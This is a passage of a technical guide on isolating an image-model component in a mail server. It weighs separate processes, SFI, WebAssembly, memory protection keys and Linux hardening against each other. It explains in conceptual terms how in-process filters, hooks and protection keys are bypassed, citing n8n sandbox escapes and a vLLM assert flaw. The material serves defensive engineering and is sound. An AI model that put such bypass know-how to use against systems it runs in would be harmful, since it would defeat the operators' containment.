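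In more recent measurements, SFI calls appear to have become faster, while switching between processes has not. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025) measured 0.023 µs for a call into their sandbox on a Pixel 7 phone, 0.13 µs for a system call, and 6.8 µs for a switch between processes. They are developing LFI as an alternative to process sandboxing, and results from a phone may not hold on a server. Still, their figure for a process switch is close to the 7.4 µs measured on a desktop five years earlier, so a few microseconds per call remains a reasonable planning assumption.

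### The cost for one attachment

Suppose someone sends the mail server an image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 pixels high, and the model needs 50 ms to classify it. Firefox decodes JPEGs one row at a time so that it can display an image while it is still arriving. If the mail server copied this design, it would make 1,080 calls for the image. With the 2020 figures, the calls alone would cost the following:

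| How the mail server calls the decoder | One empty call | 1,080 calls | Compared with 50 ms of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, in-process | 0.02 µs | 0.02 ms | 0.04% |
| SFI sandbox | 0.22 µs | 0.24 ms | 0.5% |
| Process, spinlock | 0.47 µs | 0.51 ms | 1% |
| Process, condition variable | 7.4 µs | 8.0 ms | 16% |

The mail server already has the complete attachment, so it can send the whole file in one message and wait for the result, rather than working row by row. One call at 7.4 µs adds about 0.015% to the 50 ms, which is too little to notice, so spinlocks and a reserved core are unnecessary.

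With so few calls, a process can be faster than SFI, because it adds overhead only when data crosses the boundary, while SFI slows down sandboxed code all the time. Yedidia and Garfinkel report an average slowdown of about 7% on a standard set of processor benchmarks. If inference ran on the processor and slowed down by the same amount, each image would take the mail server 3.5 ms longer, about as long as 470 process calls.

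Copying data from the decoder's process to the model's also takes time. The attachment may be only a megabyte or two, but the decoded image is about 6.2 MB at three bytes per pixel. Copying it once takes roughly 0.6 ms at an assumed 10 GB per second. Many image models work on much smaller images, such as 224 by 224 pixels. If the decoder's process also resizes the image, it needs to send only about 150 KB.

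These calculations leave out the time spent packing messages and checking replies, and on a busy server a sleeping process may also have to wait for a free core. Lefeuvre and colleagues criticize compartmentalization research for concentrating on switching overhead and neglecting overheads like these. The total can be large. When Narayan and colleagues put a text-formatting library in an SFI sandbox in an experiment with the Apache web server, throughput fell from 940 to 684 requests per second and average response time rose from 10.5 to 14 ms, even though a single SFI call takes a fraction of a microsecond. The calculation is therefore useful for ruling out bad designs, but the chosen design still needs to be measured under a realistic load.

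### Weights and the graphics card

The 2.4 MB per process is far too low for a whole image model, because the Firefox libraries have no trained weights and run on the processor. The weights of a model with 300 million two-byte parameters take up 600 MB.

Once the component moves out of the mail server, only its own process has to load the weights. The operator duplicates them only by running the component in several processes, to handle more mail or to keep users apart. Eight processes that each load their own copy of the weights need 4.8 GB.

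On the processor's side, a read-only mapping avoids most of this. Each process maps the weights file into its memory, and the kernel points all eight page tables at the same physical pages, so the weights take up 600 MB in total. A compromised process cannot use its mapping to change the weights for the others, but the operator must also deny it write access to the file. The saving disappears if the loader converts the numbers to another format, because each process then holds its own converted copy.

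A read-only mapping in main memory does not extend to the graphics card. Each process that uses the card normally has its own GPU context, the state that the driver keeps for that process, including its memory on the card and the code it has loaded. A context often takes several hundred megabytes before the program loads any weights. If each context takes 400 MB and each process loads its own copy of the weights, eight processes need 8 GB on the card, compared with 1 GB for one. If the mail server uses the card only for the image model, moving the component to its own process moves the context too. A second context is needed only if the mail server still uses the card for something else, or if the operator runs a second copy of the component.

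Starting a fresh copy of the whole component for every message is therefore slow. Copying 600 MB of weights to the card takes 60 ms at 10 GB per second, longer than the inference, and setting up the context adds more. Starting a fresh process for the decoder alone is much faster. If it takes the 2 ms that Narayan and colleagues measured, it adds 4% to the 50 ms. The decoder should be a small compiled program, because starting a Python interpreter usually takes longer than 2 ms.

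The operator could then give each message its own decoder process and send the resulting pixels to one long-running inference process. An attacker who exploits the decoder would see only their own attachment. The inference process would still handle everyone's images, but it would receive them as pixels, which are much harder to use in an attack.

### The case against splitting

Chromium has relied on process isolation for longer than most projects, and its account of memory safety acknowledges the limits of that approach. It describes the process as the smallest unit Chromium can isolate and says that processes "are not cheap", especially on Android, where additional processes cause the phone to shut down background apps and browser tabs far more often. Starting a new process to handle untrusted data is sometimes "just too expensive", and the Rule of 2 has prevented developers from shipping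 features. Chromium still considers processes and sandboxes necessary, but concludes that eliminating bugs at their source is now the least resource-intensive way to stay ahead of attackers.

This is a strong argument for memory-safe decoders on phones. It applies less to the mail server, which needs one extra process, or a small pool of them, on a machine with plenty of memory. A browser, by contrast, may need a process for each of dozens of open sites.

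The engineering work is harder to dismiss. Yedidia and Garfinkel complain that process sandboxing requires restructuring an application into a distributed system. Narayan and colleagues needed a little over two days per library on average and about 180 additional lines of code, but they had built RLBox to automate much of the work. The hardest part was writing checks for the data that came back from the sandbox. An image model that returns a single verdict needs far fewer of these checks than a JPEG library that exchanges data with its caller throughout decoding.

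Few developers have decided that the work is worthwhile. Lefeuvre and colleagues looked at 1,520 Debian packages with more than 1,000 recorded installations each and concluded that fewer than 56, or under 4%, were compartmentalized. The true share is probably lower, because the search itself found only 19 such programs. The other 37 came from looking up further software by the same developers, some of it less popular or not in Debian at all. But the search relied on keywords in the source code, so it may have missed some programs.

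Few programs are split, and the survey suggests that this is more because of the effort involved and a lack of expertise than because splitting isn't worthwhile. Academics or security professionals wrote most of the kinds of compartmentalized software it lists. Slower performance has also put developers off. Microsoft separated the graphics system in early versions of Windows NT but reversed the decision in version 4.0 because of the slowdown. Some projects broke features by making their restrictions too tight. Yet where developers did split their programs, the boundary often worked. In OpenSSH, for instance, it limited the damage from flaws that would otherwise have let attackers run code with more privileges. Most of the compartmentalized programs in the survey were not originally designed that way, so compartmentalizing an existing program is feasible.

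Mail servers are an exception to the general pattern. The survey lists Postfix, qmail, Dovecot and OpenSMTPD among its compartmentalized programs. Each already starts, supervises and exchanges messages with several processes, so adding an image model in-process would go against its design.

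## Judging restrictions enforced inside the same process

An operator who cannot move the image model out of the mail server can try to restrict it inside the server's process. They might block dangerous Python modules, replace risky functions with checked versions, or compile the decoder so that it can use only part of the process's memory. Only some of these restrictions still work once an attacker is running code inside the component.

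A restriction is open to an in-process bypass if the confined code can change the check or reach the protected resource without going through it. An in-process bypass defeats a restriction whose checking code or data lies in the same memory as the code it restricts.

| Restriction | Can the confined code change the check? | Can it avoid the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on Python or JavaScript code | Yes, once it escapes the filter | Yes, through any language feature the filter missed |
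| Hook (a checked replacement for a function) | Yes, by overwriting it | Yes, by making the system call directly |
| Filter on input data | Yes, after a first compromise | Yes, with input the filter misjudges |
| SFI or WebAssembly | No, if the verifier or compiler is correct | Only through mistakes in the host program's own code |
| Memory protection keys on x86 processors | Yes, with one instruction, unless other measures prevent it | Sometimes, through the kernel |
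| Separate process with fewer privileges | No, if the kernel and processor are correct | Only through access the operator left open |

### Filters, blocked imports and hooks

A program that runs other people's Python scripts often filters them first. It parses each script into a syntax tree, a structured form of its statements, and rejects the script if the tree contains a forbidden import or name. Otherwise, it runs the script with a shortened list of built-in functions. The interpreter can still open files and start programs, because the process it runs in can. Python objects also hold references to other objects, so a script that reaches a suitable object can follow references to functions that the filter should hide. Whoever writes the filter has to foresee every such route, and a new version of Python may add one.

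Blocking new imports leaves a similar gap because it doesn't affect modules that are already loaded. Python keeps those in a table in memory.

The mail server's operator could also hook the C library's function for opening files so that it refuses the path of the TLS key. This works as long as the decoder's code runs as written. An attacker who runs machine code in the process can overwrite the hook or make the system call directly, and the kernel then opens the file because the server's user ID permits it. The attacker may not need the file, since the key is already in the process's memory.

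An input filter, such as a limit on an image's dimensions, runs before the decoder, so the attacker cannot tamper with it in advance. But the filter has to interpret the file the same way the decoder does, and attackers look for files that two programs interpret differently. Once a malicious image gets through, the attacker can disable the filter for later messages.

A filter on Python code would also miss an attack on the image model through a flaw in the C decoder. Such a flaw lets the attacker run machine code, which never passes through the Python interpreter.

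### A check that disappears in optimized mode

A check in the source code can be missing from the running program. This happened in vLLM with activation functions, the simple mathematical functions that a neural network applies between its layers. A model's configuration file can name the function to use, and vLLM imported the Python object with that name after checking that the name began with `torch.nn.modules.`, the prefix for PyTorch's own building blocks. According to vLLM's advisory, which Corgea reprints, this check was the only security control.

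The developers had written the test as an `assert`, a Python statement meant for catching programming mistakes. Python skips these statements in optimized mode, which an operator sets with `-O` or the `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` environment variable. Without the test, a malicious configuration file could name something else for vLLM to import and call, which would run code with vLLM's privileges while the model was loading. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) dates the advisory to 16 June, and NVD lists 0.22.0 as the fixed version.

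NVD's description says any unauthenticated attacker could run code on the server, which makes the flaw sound easier to exploit than it was. The advisory lists three conditions: the victim had to load the attacker's model, vLLM had to be running in optimized mode, and the model had to be a cross-encoder, a type that scores pairs of texts. The advisory says people use optimized mode in production but doesn't say how many.

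The suggested repair is an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error, which Python keeps in every mode. This fixes one check, but according to the advisory, about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function. The function does no validation itself, so a new call without its own check could bring the problem back. Someone auditing a Python component should search for security checks written as `assert` and look for `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` in the process's environment.

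### n8n's Python sandbox

n8n is an open-source platform for connecting applications into automated workflows. Its Code node runs JavaScript or Python that users write themselves. Anyone who can edit a workflow therefore starts with code running inside the component, which is roughly what an attacker would have after compromising the mail server's decoder. The user's Python has to pass a filter first, while the decoder's attacker would already have machine code. n8n also stores credentials for the applications it connects, so it has something worth protecting.

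n8n's *Set up task runners* explains where this code runs. A task runner executes the script and returns the result to the main n8n program. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process. In external mode, the runner works in a sidecar container, which is a second container next to n8n's own. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of files, other processes and the network.

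The internal runner is a separate process, but it has the same user ID and group ID as n8n. Although the page tables separate the two processes' memory, the kernel lets an attacker who escapes the Python filter open any file that n8n can open. n8n calls this mode "insecure by design" and warns that escaped code has the same access as n8n itself, including to stored credentials.

On Linux, a process can sometimes read the memory and environment variables of another process with the same user ID through /proc. The internal runner therefore can get much of the data n8n holds through the kernel, even though it cannot change n8n's page table. Apache Airflow, another workflow platform, sets a flag on its worker processes to prevent such reads.

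Five public advisories published between January and June 2026 describe ways to escape the Python sandbox. Their stated impacts come, in order, from GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and *CVE-2026-49444* (2026).

| Flaw | Date in 2026 | Stated impact in internal mode | Stated impact in external mode |
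|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January | Takeover of the whole n8n instance | Code runs in the sidecar container, not on the main node |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 February | Code runs outside the sandbox; severity 9.9 out of 10 | Escape reaches only the sidecar container; lower severity |
| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 February | Possible full compromise of the n8n host | Possible access to other tasks on the same runner |
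| CVE-2026-42234 | 29 April | Not stated separately | Code runs in the task runner container |
| CVE-2026-49444 | 16 June | Not stated separately | Code runs in the task runner container |

Other databases give later dates for the last two. NVD's *CVE-2026-42234 Detail* (2026) gives 4 May, and *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives 23 June. Both descriptions mention only the container, but this doesn't show that internal mode is safe, because n8n's general warning still applies.

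The first flaw shows how hard such filters are to maintain. According to SC Media's *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE*, the filter examined the syntax tree, blocked outside modules and removed many dangerous built-in functions. But it did not cover the attributes that Python 3.10 added to one kind of error object, so a script could cause such an error and get a reference to an object that the filter was supposed to withhold. Similarly, the third flaw arose because the sandbox did not sufficiently restrict some of Python's built-in objects.

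JFrog, the security company that found the first flaw, also found one in n8n's filter for JavaScript expressions. The filter looked for a forbidden name in one written form and missed it in another.

The five advisories don't show that anyone used the flaws in attacks. CISA recorded only a proof of concept for the first flaw, two days after publication, and exploiting any of the five required an account on the n8n server. The number of advisories may partly reflect closer scrutiny after the first flaw became public. Still, n8n repaired the filter each time, and someone then found another way through. None of the advisories describes an escape from the external container.

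Even in external mode, an attacker who takes over a runner may reach other users' tasks if several users' scripts run on it, as in the third flaw. The attacker can also return false results to n8n.

Operators can easily mistake which mode an installation uses. GCVE's record gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but n8n's setup guide says that external mode needs a second container and further settings. n8n has deprecated internal mode but still lists it as the default. In version 1.x, if task runners are left disabled, scripts run inside the main process with no isolation. An operator should therefore check `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` and confirm that the second container is running. Versions 2.21.8 and 2.22.4 fix all five flaws, but GitLab lists no fixed 1.x version for CVE-2026-25115.

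### Software fault isolation, step by step

SFI works on machine code, so it can confine an attacker who has taken over a C decoder. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) describes how Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) does this on ARM64, the processor type in most phones and some servers. LFI gives each sandbox 4 GiB of addresses and reserves two registers (storage slots inside the processor). The base register always holds the sandbox's starting address, and the address register holds the address being accessed.

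1. A modified compiler inserts an instruction before each access through an ordinary pointer. The instruction puts the upper 32 bits of the base register and the lower 32 bits of the pointer into the address register.
2. A verifier reads the finished machine code. It rejects the program if any instruction changes the base register, sets the address register in some other way, or accesses memory through another register. The stack pointer has its own rules.
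3. The host program loads the accepted code into the sandbox and leaves 4 GiB of addresses unmapped on each side.

The address that the processor uses is therefore

address = base + (pointer mod 2³²).

Suppose the sandbox begins at hexadecimal address 7 0000 0000 and an attacker changes a pointer to 2 1234 5678, where the host program keeps the TLS key. The inserted instruction replaces the 2 with a 7, so the access goes to 7 1234 5678, inside the sandbox. The decoder may then produce wrong output, but it does not read the key.

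The unmapped regions at the sandbox's edges prevent reads from continuing into the host program's memory. If an eight-byte read starts at the sandbox's last byte, it runs into an unmapped region, so the processor raises a fault and the sandboxed program stops.

An attacker gains nothing by jumping past the inserted instruction, because every load and store still uses a register that points into the sandbox or the unmapped regions. Jumps must also stay inside the sandbox, except for those to a few fixed entry points in the LFI runtime. The runtime is the part of the host program that handles requests such as sending network packets, so it does some of the kernel's work. It must also keep the sandboxed code from changing its own instructions after verification.

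The operator has to trust the verifier, the runtime and the processor, but not the compiler or the decoder, because the verifier checks their output. This trust carries a real risk, since earlier versions of LFI accepted some instructions that could change registers in ways its developers had not expected.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia, who work on LFI, have since proved that the verifier is correct for ARM64. They went through all 2³² possible instruction encodings and, for each one the verifier accepts, used an automated solver to confirm that the instruction cannot access memory outside the sandbox and that it preserves the rules about the registers. The verifier checks each instruction separately, so if every accepted instruction preserves the rules, any sequence of them does too.

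The check took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants. It found no bugs in the verifier, but it exposed errors and omissions in the written specification. The proof assumes that the runtime is correct. It also does not cover x86-64, the most common type of server processor, because the verifier there has to recognize sequences of instructions, and there are too many sequences to check one by one.

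### WebAssembly and the code around the sandbox

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that confines programs in a similar way. A WebAssembly program can refer to memory only by an offset into a block called its linear memory. A validator checks the program, and a compiler then translates it into machine code that keeps each access within the block. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and colleagues, 2025) counts WebAssembly among the most widely used forms of SFI. Firefox uses WebAssembly through RLBox to confine libraries that handle fonts, XML and audio.

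Unlike LFI, WebAssembly usually requires the operator to trust the compiler that produces the machine code. Sotoudeh and Yedidia object that this makes security depend on a large program. The operator also has to trust the functions that the host program lets the sandboxed code call, because restricting the code's memory access does not restrict what those functions do.

n8n had trouble with a WebAssembly sandbox before the five flaws of 2026. Versions before 2.0.0 could run Python in Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Rapid7's *n8n:CVE-2025-68668* (2025) describes a flaw that let a workflow editor run operating-system commands with n8n's privileges, and Trovato (2026), in *Technical Advisory*, treats it as an escape from WebAssembly. Pyodide lets Python code call JavaScript functions, so an escape of this kind need not break any memory check.

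The host program can also defeat SFI by trusting data it reads from the sandbox. Bars and colleagues tested this in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js. V8 keeps most of a script's objects in a region of 1 TiB (2⁴⁰ bytes). The objects refer to each other by 40-bit offsets, which cannot point outside the region. To refer to something outside, an object holds an index into a table that the attacker cannot edit.

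The test assumed that the attacker already had full control of the memory in this region. Whenever V8's trusted code read a value from the region, the testing tool could change that value and watch for memory errors outside the region. It found 19 security bugs that would let an attacker bypass the sandbox. In some, trusted code read the same value twice, so an attacker could supply a harmless value for the check and a harmful one for the use.

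A JavaScript engine is an unusually difficult case because trusted and untrusted code exchange data almost constantly. The mail server's decoder only receives one file and returns one grid of pixels, so SFI is a plausible choice for it. SFI suits the whole image model less well because the inference code depends on graphics card libraries that the operator usually cannot recompile.

### Memory protection keys

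Memory protection keys let the processor enforce different permissions for different pages in one process, without an added instruction before each access. On x86 processors, the kernel tags each page with one of 16 keys in the page table. A 32-bit register called PKRU holds two bits for each key, one that forbids all access to pages with that key and one that forbids only writing.

The mail server could use the mechanism as follows:

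1. At start-up, it asks the kernel to tag the pages that hold the TLS key with protection key 1.
2. Before it calls the decoder, it changes PKRU to forbid access to those pages.
3. If the decoder tries to read the TLS key, the processor raises a fault.
4. When the decoder returns, the server changes PKRU back.

Changing the PKRU register takes 11 to 260 processor cycles, according to *Efficient Sealable Protection Keys for RISC-V* (2020). On a 4 GHz processor that is at most 65 nanoseconds, while waking another process takes several microseconds. The change is fast because it does not involve the kernel. Any code in the process can run the WRPKRU instruction, so a compromised decoder can use it to give itself access to the TLS key.

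*Unlimited Lives* (2022) concludes that x86 protection keys cannot enforce isolation on their own. It notes that ARMv8-A and IBM Power processors have similar mechanisms but reserve the register that controls permissions for privileged code. This prevents a compromised component from changing the permissions itself, but it also means a program needs the kernel's help to switch them.

On x86, developers have to add several measures. *ERIM* (2018) inspects the process's executable code for WRPKRU and for XRSTOR, which can also change the register, and allows only occurrences that an attacker cannot misuse. x86 instructions vary in length, so the bytes of WRPKRU can occur by accident inside other instructions, and the inspection has to find those too. The system must also prevent any page from being both writable and executable, or the attacker could write a new WRPKRU into memory after the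 inspection.

*The Endokernel* (2021) removes the WRPKRU instruction from untrusted code. Only call gates, short pieces of trusted code that change the permissions and continue at a fixed place, contain it. Without such gates, an attacker could reuse a WRPKRU instruction elsewhere in the process, even without adding code.

On Linux, code can also bypass protection keys by asking the kernel to read or write the process's own memory through a file in /proc. *Friend or Foe Inside?* (Gülmez, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) lists system call filtering among the measures researchers have used to harden these sandboxes. Reusing protection keys can expose memory too. When a program releases a key, the kernel marks it as free but leaves the old tag on its pages, so whichever part of the program receives that key next may be able to access those pages.

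The operator of such a system therefore trusts the code inspection, the gates and the system-call filter, in addition to the processor and kernel, which a separate process also relies on. In return, switching between domains is fast, and the system can sometimes recover from errors. Gülmez and colleagues used protection keys to isolate C libraries called from Rust programs. If a library accesses memory outside its domain, their system discards the domain and returns an error to the caller. A mail server built this way could reject the malformed image and keep running.

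### Why Spectre weakened confidentiality

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks that can let sandboxed code read the rest of its process even when the memory checks are correct. To save time, a processor that reaches a bounds check before the result is ready predicts the result and continues. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded instructions may already have read a secret and used it to choose which data to load into the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can sometimes infer the secret by timing later memory accesses.

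Spectre by itself threatens confidentiality but not integrity, because the processor discards any writes made while following a wrong prediction. A verifier like LFI's does not rule out Spectre. Sotoudeh and Yedidia's proof uses a formal description of each instruction that leaves out prediction and timing. LFI computes addresses in a way that leaves no bounds check for the processor to mispredict, but processors also predict the destinations of jumps, and the host program still has its own checks.

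Browsers were especially exposed because they run code from untrusted sites, and pages from different sites could share a process. A malicious page could read another site's data from that process. Browser makers first made the browsers' clocks less precise, but an attacker can compensate by repeating the measurement many times. Chrome then turned on site isolation for desktop users in 2018, giving each site its own process, and Firefox followed in 2021. Gülmez and colleagues write that site isolation in Chrome took several years of engineering.

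Giving each site its own process keeps other sites' data out of the attacker's address space, where the simplest Spectre attacks could read it. Processes can still share caches and prediction hardware, so operating system and processor makers added further protections against leaks between processes.

On the mail server, Spectre matters mainly if an attacker has already taken over a decoder inside an SFI sandbox. The sandbox should still prevent the attacker from altering mail, but it is less reliable at keeping the TLS key secret. The key can be as short as 32 bytes, so even a very slow leak could reveal it. An operator who needs to keep secrets from a compromised decoder should run the decoder in a process that does not contain them.

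### Security boundaries and security features

Software vendors have to decide which bypasses count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's published criteria for Windows distinguish security boundaries from security features. A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft's list includes the boundaries between a program and the kernel, between processes, between users, and between virtual machines. Microsoft intends to issue a security update for a flaw that lets an unauthorized process read another's memory, if the flaw is severe enough.

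Some security features, such as disk encryption, receive the same commitment. Others count only as defence in depth, meaning they make an attack harder but have known limits. Examples are memory address randomization, the rule that data memory is not executable, and Control Flow Guard, which restricts where a program can jump. All three work inside the process they protect. Microsoft does not issue updates for bypasses by default, although it may fix them in a later version of Windows. It reasons that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker also needs another vulnerability or some other technique.

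Microsoft treats something as a boundary in Windows only if its list includes it, and the list includes no boundary between a library and the program that calls it. Microsoft therefore promises no separation between a mail server on Windows and a decoder in the same process. Windows Server Containers are not on the list either. Microsoft says they share a kernel and are unsuitable for separating hostile customers, though the ordinary boundaries between users still apply inside them.

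These criteria are company policy, so they show what Microsoft is prepared to maintain, not how strong each mechanism is. A vendor may also patch bypasses of a restriction that is not a strong boundary, as n8n did with its Python filter. Whether the vendor promises to fix bypasses still matters when choosing a product. Without that promise, the operator should not rely on the restriction alone to protect a secret.

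Java's developers eventually gave up on the SecurityManager, an in-process restriction they had maintained for decades. It dates from the 1990s, when browsers ran small Java programs called applets from any website. Before a Java library function opened a file or a network connection, it checked with the SecurityManager whether the calling code had permission. Every sensitive function had to make this check correctly, because an attacker could exploit a single one that did not. Researchers and attackers found many escapes over the years.

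Browsers later dropped applets, and few other programs used the SecurityManager, but Java's developers still had to maintain its checks throughout the library. They marked the SecurityManager for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). To confine untrusted code, they pointed users to mechanisms outside the Java runtime, such as containers and virtual machines. The SecurityManager was hard to maintain largely because it had to protect a huge library with checks in many places, so its removal does not show that memory-safe languages are useless for isolation.

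### When in-process restrictions are worth using

Even a restriction that an attacker can bypass has some value. Most faults on a mail server are accidents, and a hook that blocks opening the wrong file works well against a programming mistake. A limit on image dimensions stops a sender from exhausting the server's memory with a tiny file that expands into billions of pixels. The limit would not survive a compromise, but it still works here because it applies before the decoder runs.

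These measures also make deliberate attacks harder. Address randomization, for example, would have seriously hindered attackers exploiting the vLLM media flaw if the address had not leaked. An attacker may need a second flaw to get past each restriction, and some will not find one. But once someone publishes a working bypass, other attackers can use it against every installation without the fix.

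SFI deserves more confidence than a filter or a hook, and in some programs it is a better choice than a separate process. Sotoudeh and Yedidia argue that switching between processes is far too slow for many applications. A program that uses a separate process also has to convert its data into messages and back, which Gülmez and colleagues identify as the main source of overhead in Sandcrust, a tool that moves unsafe library calls from Rust programs into another process. For a program that makes many short calls to a library, as Firefox does, SFI can be faster than a separate process and still prevent the library from overwriting the rest of the program.

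The mail server needs only one call per attachment, so its operator has more reason to use SFI as a second layer, confining the decoder inside a process that also has few privileges. An attacker who exploited the decoder would then have to escape the SFI sandbox before reading other data in that process, such as pictures from earlier messages. Chrome similarly runs V8's heap sandbox inside an already restricted process.

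## Setting up the separate process and removing its privileges

A separate process keeps the image component out of the mail server's memory, but by default the component still runs under the server's user ID and has most of that user's access. Developers often leave it this way, assuming that a separate process is already confined.

### A child process with the parent's user ID

If the mail server starts the component as a new program under its own user ID, an attacker who takes over the component can still open any file the server can, as with n8n's internal task runner. Those files possibly include the one that holds the TLS key. The attacker can also stop the server, because the kernel lets a process send a kill signal to other processes with the same user ID.

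The attacker may even be able to read the server's memory through ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to inspect and control other processes. On many Linux systems, the `ptrace_scope` setting limits who may do this. According to Linux kernel documentation, when it is 0, a process can attach to any other process with the same user ID, as long as the target is "dumpable". A process normally stops being dumpable when it switches user IDs, which gives some protection to a mail server that started as root and then gave up root, but not to one that a service manager launched directly under an ordinary ID.

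When the setting is 1, the usual default, a process without special privileges can normally attach only to its own descendants. The mail server could then debug the component, but not the reverse. According to the Linux man-pages, this restriction is meant to stop a compromised program from, for example, attaching to the same user's SSH session and stealing credentials. It does not cover the environment variables in /proc, and Horn and Kerrisk's *ptrace.2* notes that user namespaces (a Linux feature that gives a process its own set of user IDs) can bypass it.

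Giving the component its own user ID blocks all of these routes, whatever the value of `ptrace_scope`.

### OpenSSH's privilege separation

OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, had a problem much like the mail server's. It has to parse complicated messages before it has authenticated the senders, and it needs root privileges and a private key. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how they split the program in two.

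For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor forks a child to handle the network traffic. The child changes its root directory to an empty one where it cannot create files, then switches to a user ID and group ID that nothing else uses. To perform a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor over a socket, and the monitor accepts only the few requests that are valid at that stage of the login. If the child needs a file it isn't allowed to open, the monitor can open the file and send the descriptor, and the kernel adds a matching entry to the child's descriptor table.

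The split changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, then ran without privileges. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. Privilege separation is now mandatory in OpenSSH, and according to its instructions, no other service should use the child's account.

The hardest part was getting the child to run as the logged-in user after login. Only root can make that change, so the child exports its state to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child that imports the state. The image component never has to change identity, so the mail server can copy the design without this step.

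Provos and colleagues also listed attacks that their design did not prevent. A compromised child could still connect to local network services that trust the machine's address, collect some information about the system, and exhaust the machine's resources by starting processes or running long computations. Linux has since gained better tools for preventing these attacks.

### The steps for the image component

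The table lists the steps in order, assuming that a small launcher that still has root privileges starts the component. The last two columns describe an attacker who can run code in the component.

| Step | What the attacker loses | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a new program with a clean environment and only its two pipes | Direct access to the server's memory; tokens in environment variables; the database connection and listening socket | The server's files, signals, possibly ptrace, the network, every system call |
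| 2. Pass in the weights as an open, read-only file | Nothing yet, but the component no longer needs access to the weights' directory | The same as after step 1 |
| 3. Switch to its own user and group IDs | The server's private files; signals and ptrace against the server | Files that every user can read, programs that grant privileges, the network, every system call |
| 4. Forbid new privileges | Programs that run with their owner's privileges, as a way back to root | Files that every user can read, the network, every system call |
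| 5. Restrict files | Almost all files | The weights, the pipes, the network, every system call |
| 6. Remove the network | Internal services, the cloud metadata service, the internet | The weights, the pipes, every remaining system call |
| 7. Filter system calls | Most of the kernel's entry points, including those that start programs | The permitted calls and the graphics driver |
| 8. Cap memory, time and processes | The ability to exhaust the machine | Attachments sent to the component, its verdicts, the permitted calls and the graphics driver |

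First, the launcher uses exec to replace the copied memory with a new program. It should pass only a short list of chosen environment variables, because a list of secrets to remove will miss secrets added later. It also sets the close-on-exec flag on every file descriptor except the pipes.

In the second step, the launcher opens the weights file and passes the descriptor to the component, as the OpenSSH monitor does, so the component can read the weights without permission to open the file. The file should belong to a different user than the one the component runs as, so that the component cannot reopen it for writing.

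In the third step, the launcher must change the group IDs before the user ID, because a process that has given up root can no longer change its groups. It must also replace the saved user ID, or the component could switch back to root. If the operator runs one decoder per message, the decoders may share a user ID and be able to signal each other. The fifth step can prevent this.

The fourth step stops the process from gaining privileges through setuid programs such as sudo, which run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. Once a process sets the `no_new_privs` flag, the kernel ignores the setuid marking for that process and all its descendants. Nothing can clear the flag. An unprivileged process has to set it before using Landlock or seccomp, which the next steps use.

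### Restricting files and the network

Linux has two main ways to restrict a process's access to files. A mount namespace gives the process its own view of the file system, which can omit most directories. Landlock does not change that view but makes the kernel refuse access to restricted files. The talk Landlock (2025) presents the two as independent, so an operator can use both.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2025) explains how a process restricts itself. The process creates a ruleset listing the kinds of action to deny by default, such as reading, writing and executing files. It then adds exceptions for particular directories, sets `no_new_privs` and applies the ruleset. After that, it can add restrictions but not remove them, and its child processes inherit them. Files it opened earlier stay usable, so a component that has already loaded its weights and libraries may need no exceptions.

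Landlock also stops a restricted process from using ptrace on processes outside its own sandbox, and newer versions can block signals to them. Salaün lists several operations that Landlock could not restrict in 2025, including changing a file's permissions and looking up its size or owner. Ordinary file permissions still apply to these operations, which is one reason to change the user ID as well.

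The launcher can cut off the component's network access by putting it in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. The pipes keep working because they don't use the network. Landlock alone is weaker because the network rules Salaün describes for it cover only TCP, the protocol behind web and mail connections. An attacker could still send data over UDP, which most domain-name lookups use.

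Programs on the same machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, some of which appear as files. A network namespace doesn't block the ones that appear as files. Landlock can restrict them from version 9 of its interface, according to the kernel patch *Document FS access right for pathname UNIX sockets*. On older kernels, the operator can use a mount namespace that leaves out the socket files.

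Creating mount and network namespaces and changing the root directory normally require root privileges, so the launcher must do whichever of these the operator wants before the third step. Alternatively, an ordinary process can create a user namespace, which gives it enough privilege to create the other namespaces, but some systems disable this feature because it exposes more kernel code.

### Filtering system calls and setting limits

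With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. If an argument is a pointer, the filter cannot read the memory it points to. It can therefore block opening files altogether but cannot allow one path and refuse another, so seccomp doesn't replace Landlock.

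A filter can list either the calls it permits or the calls it forbids. A list of permitted calls is practical here because the decoder always does the same job and, once running, needs to do little more than read, write, allocate memory and exit. Such a list also blocks any calls that a new kernel adds. Either kind of filter should block io_uring, which lets a program submit file and network operations without a separate system call for each.

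Returning an error for a forbidden call lets a library carry on if it can do without the call, but also lets an attacker keep trying. Killing the process is easier to notice, but a harmless call that the developer forgot to allow then stops mail classification.

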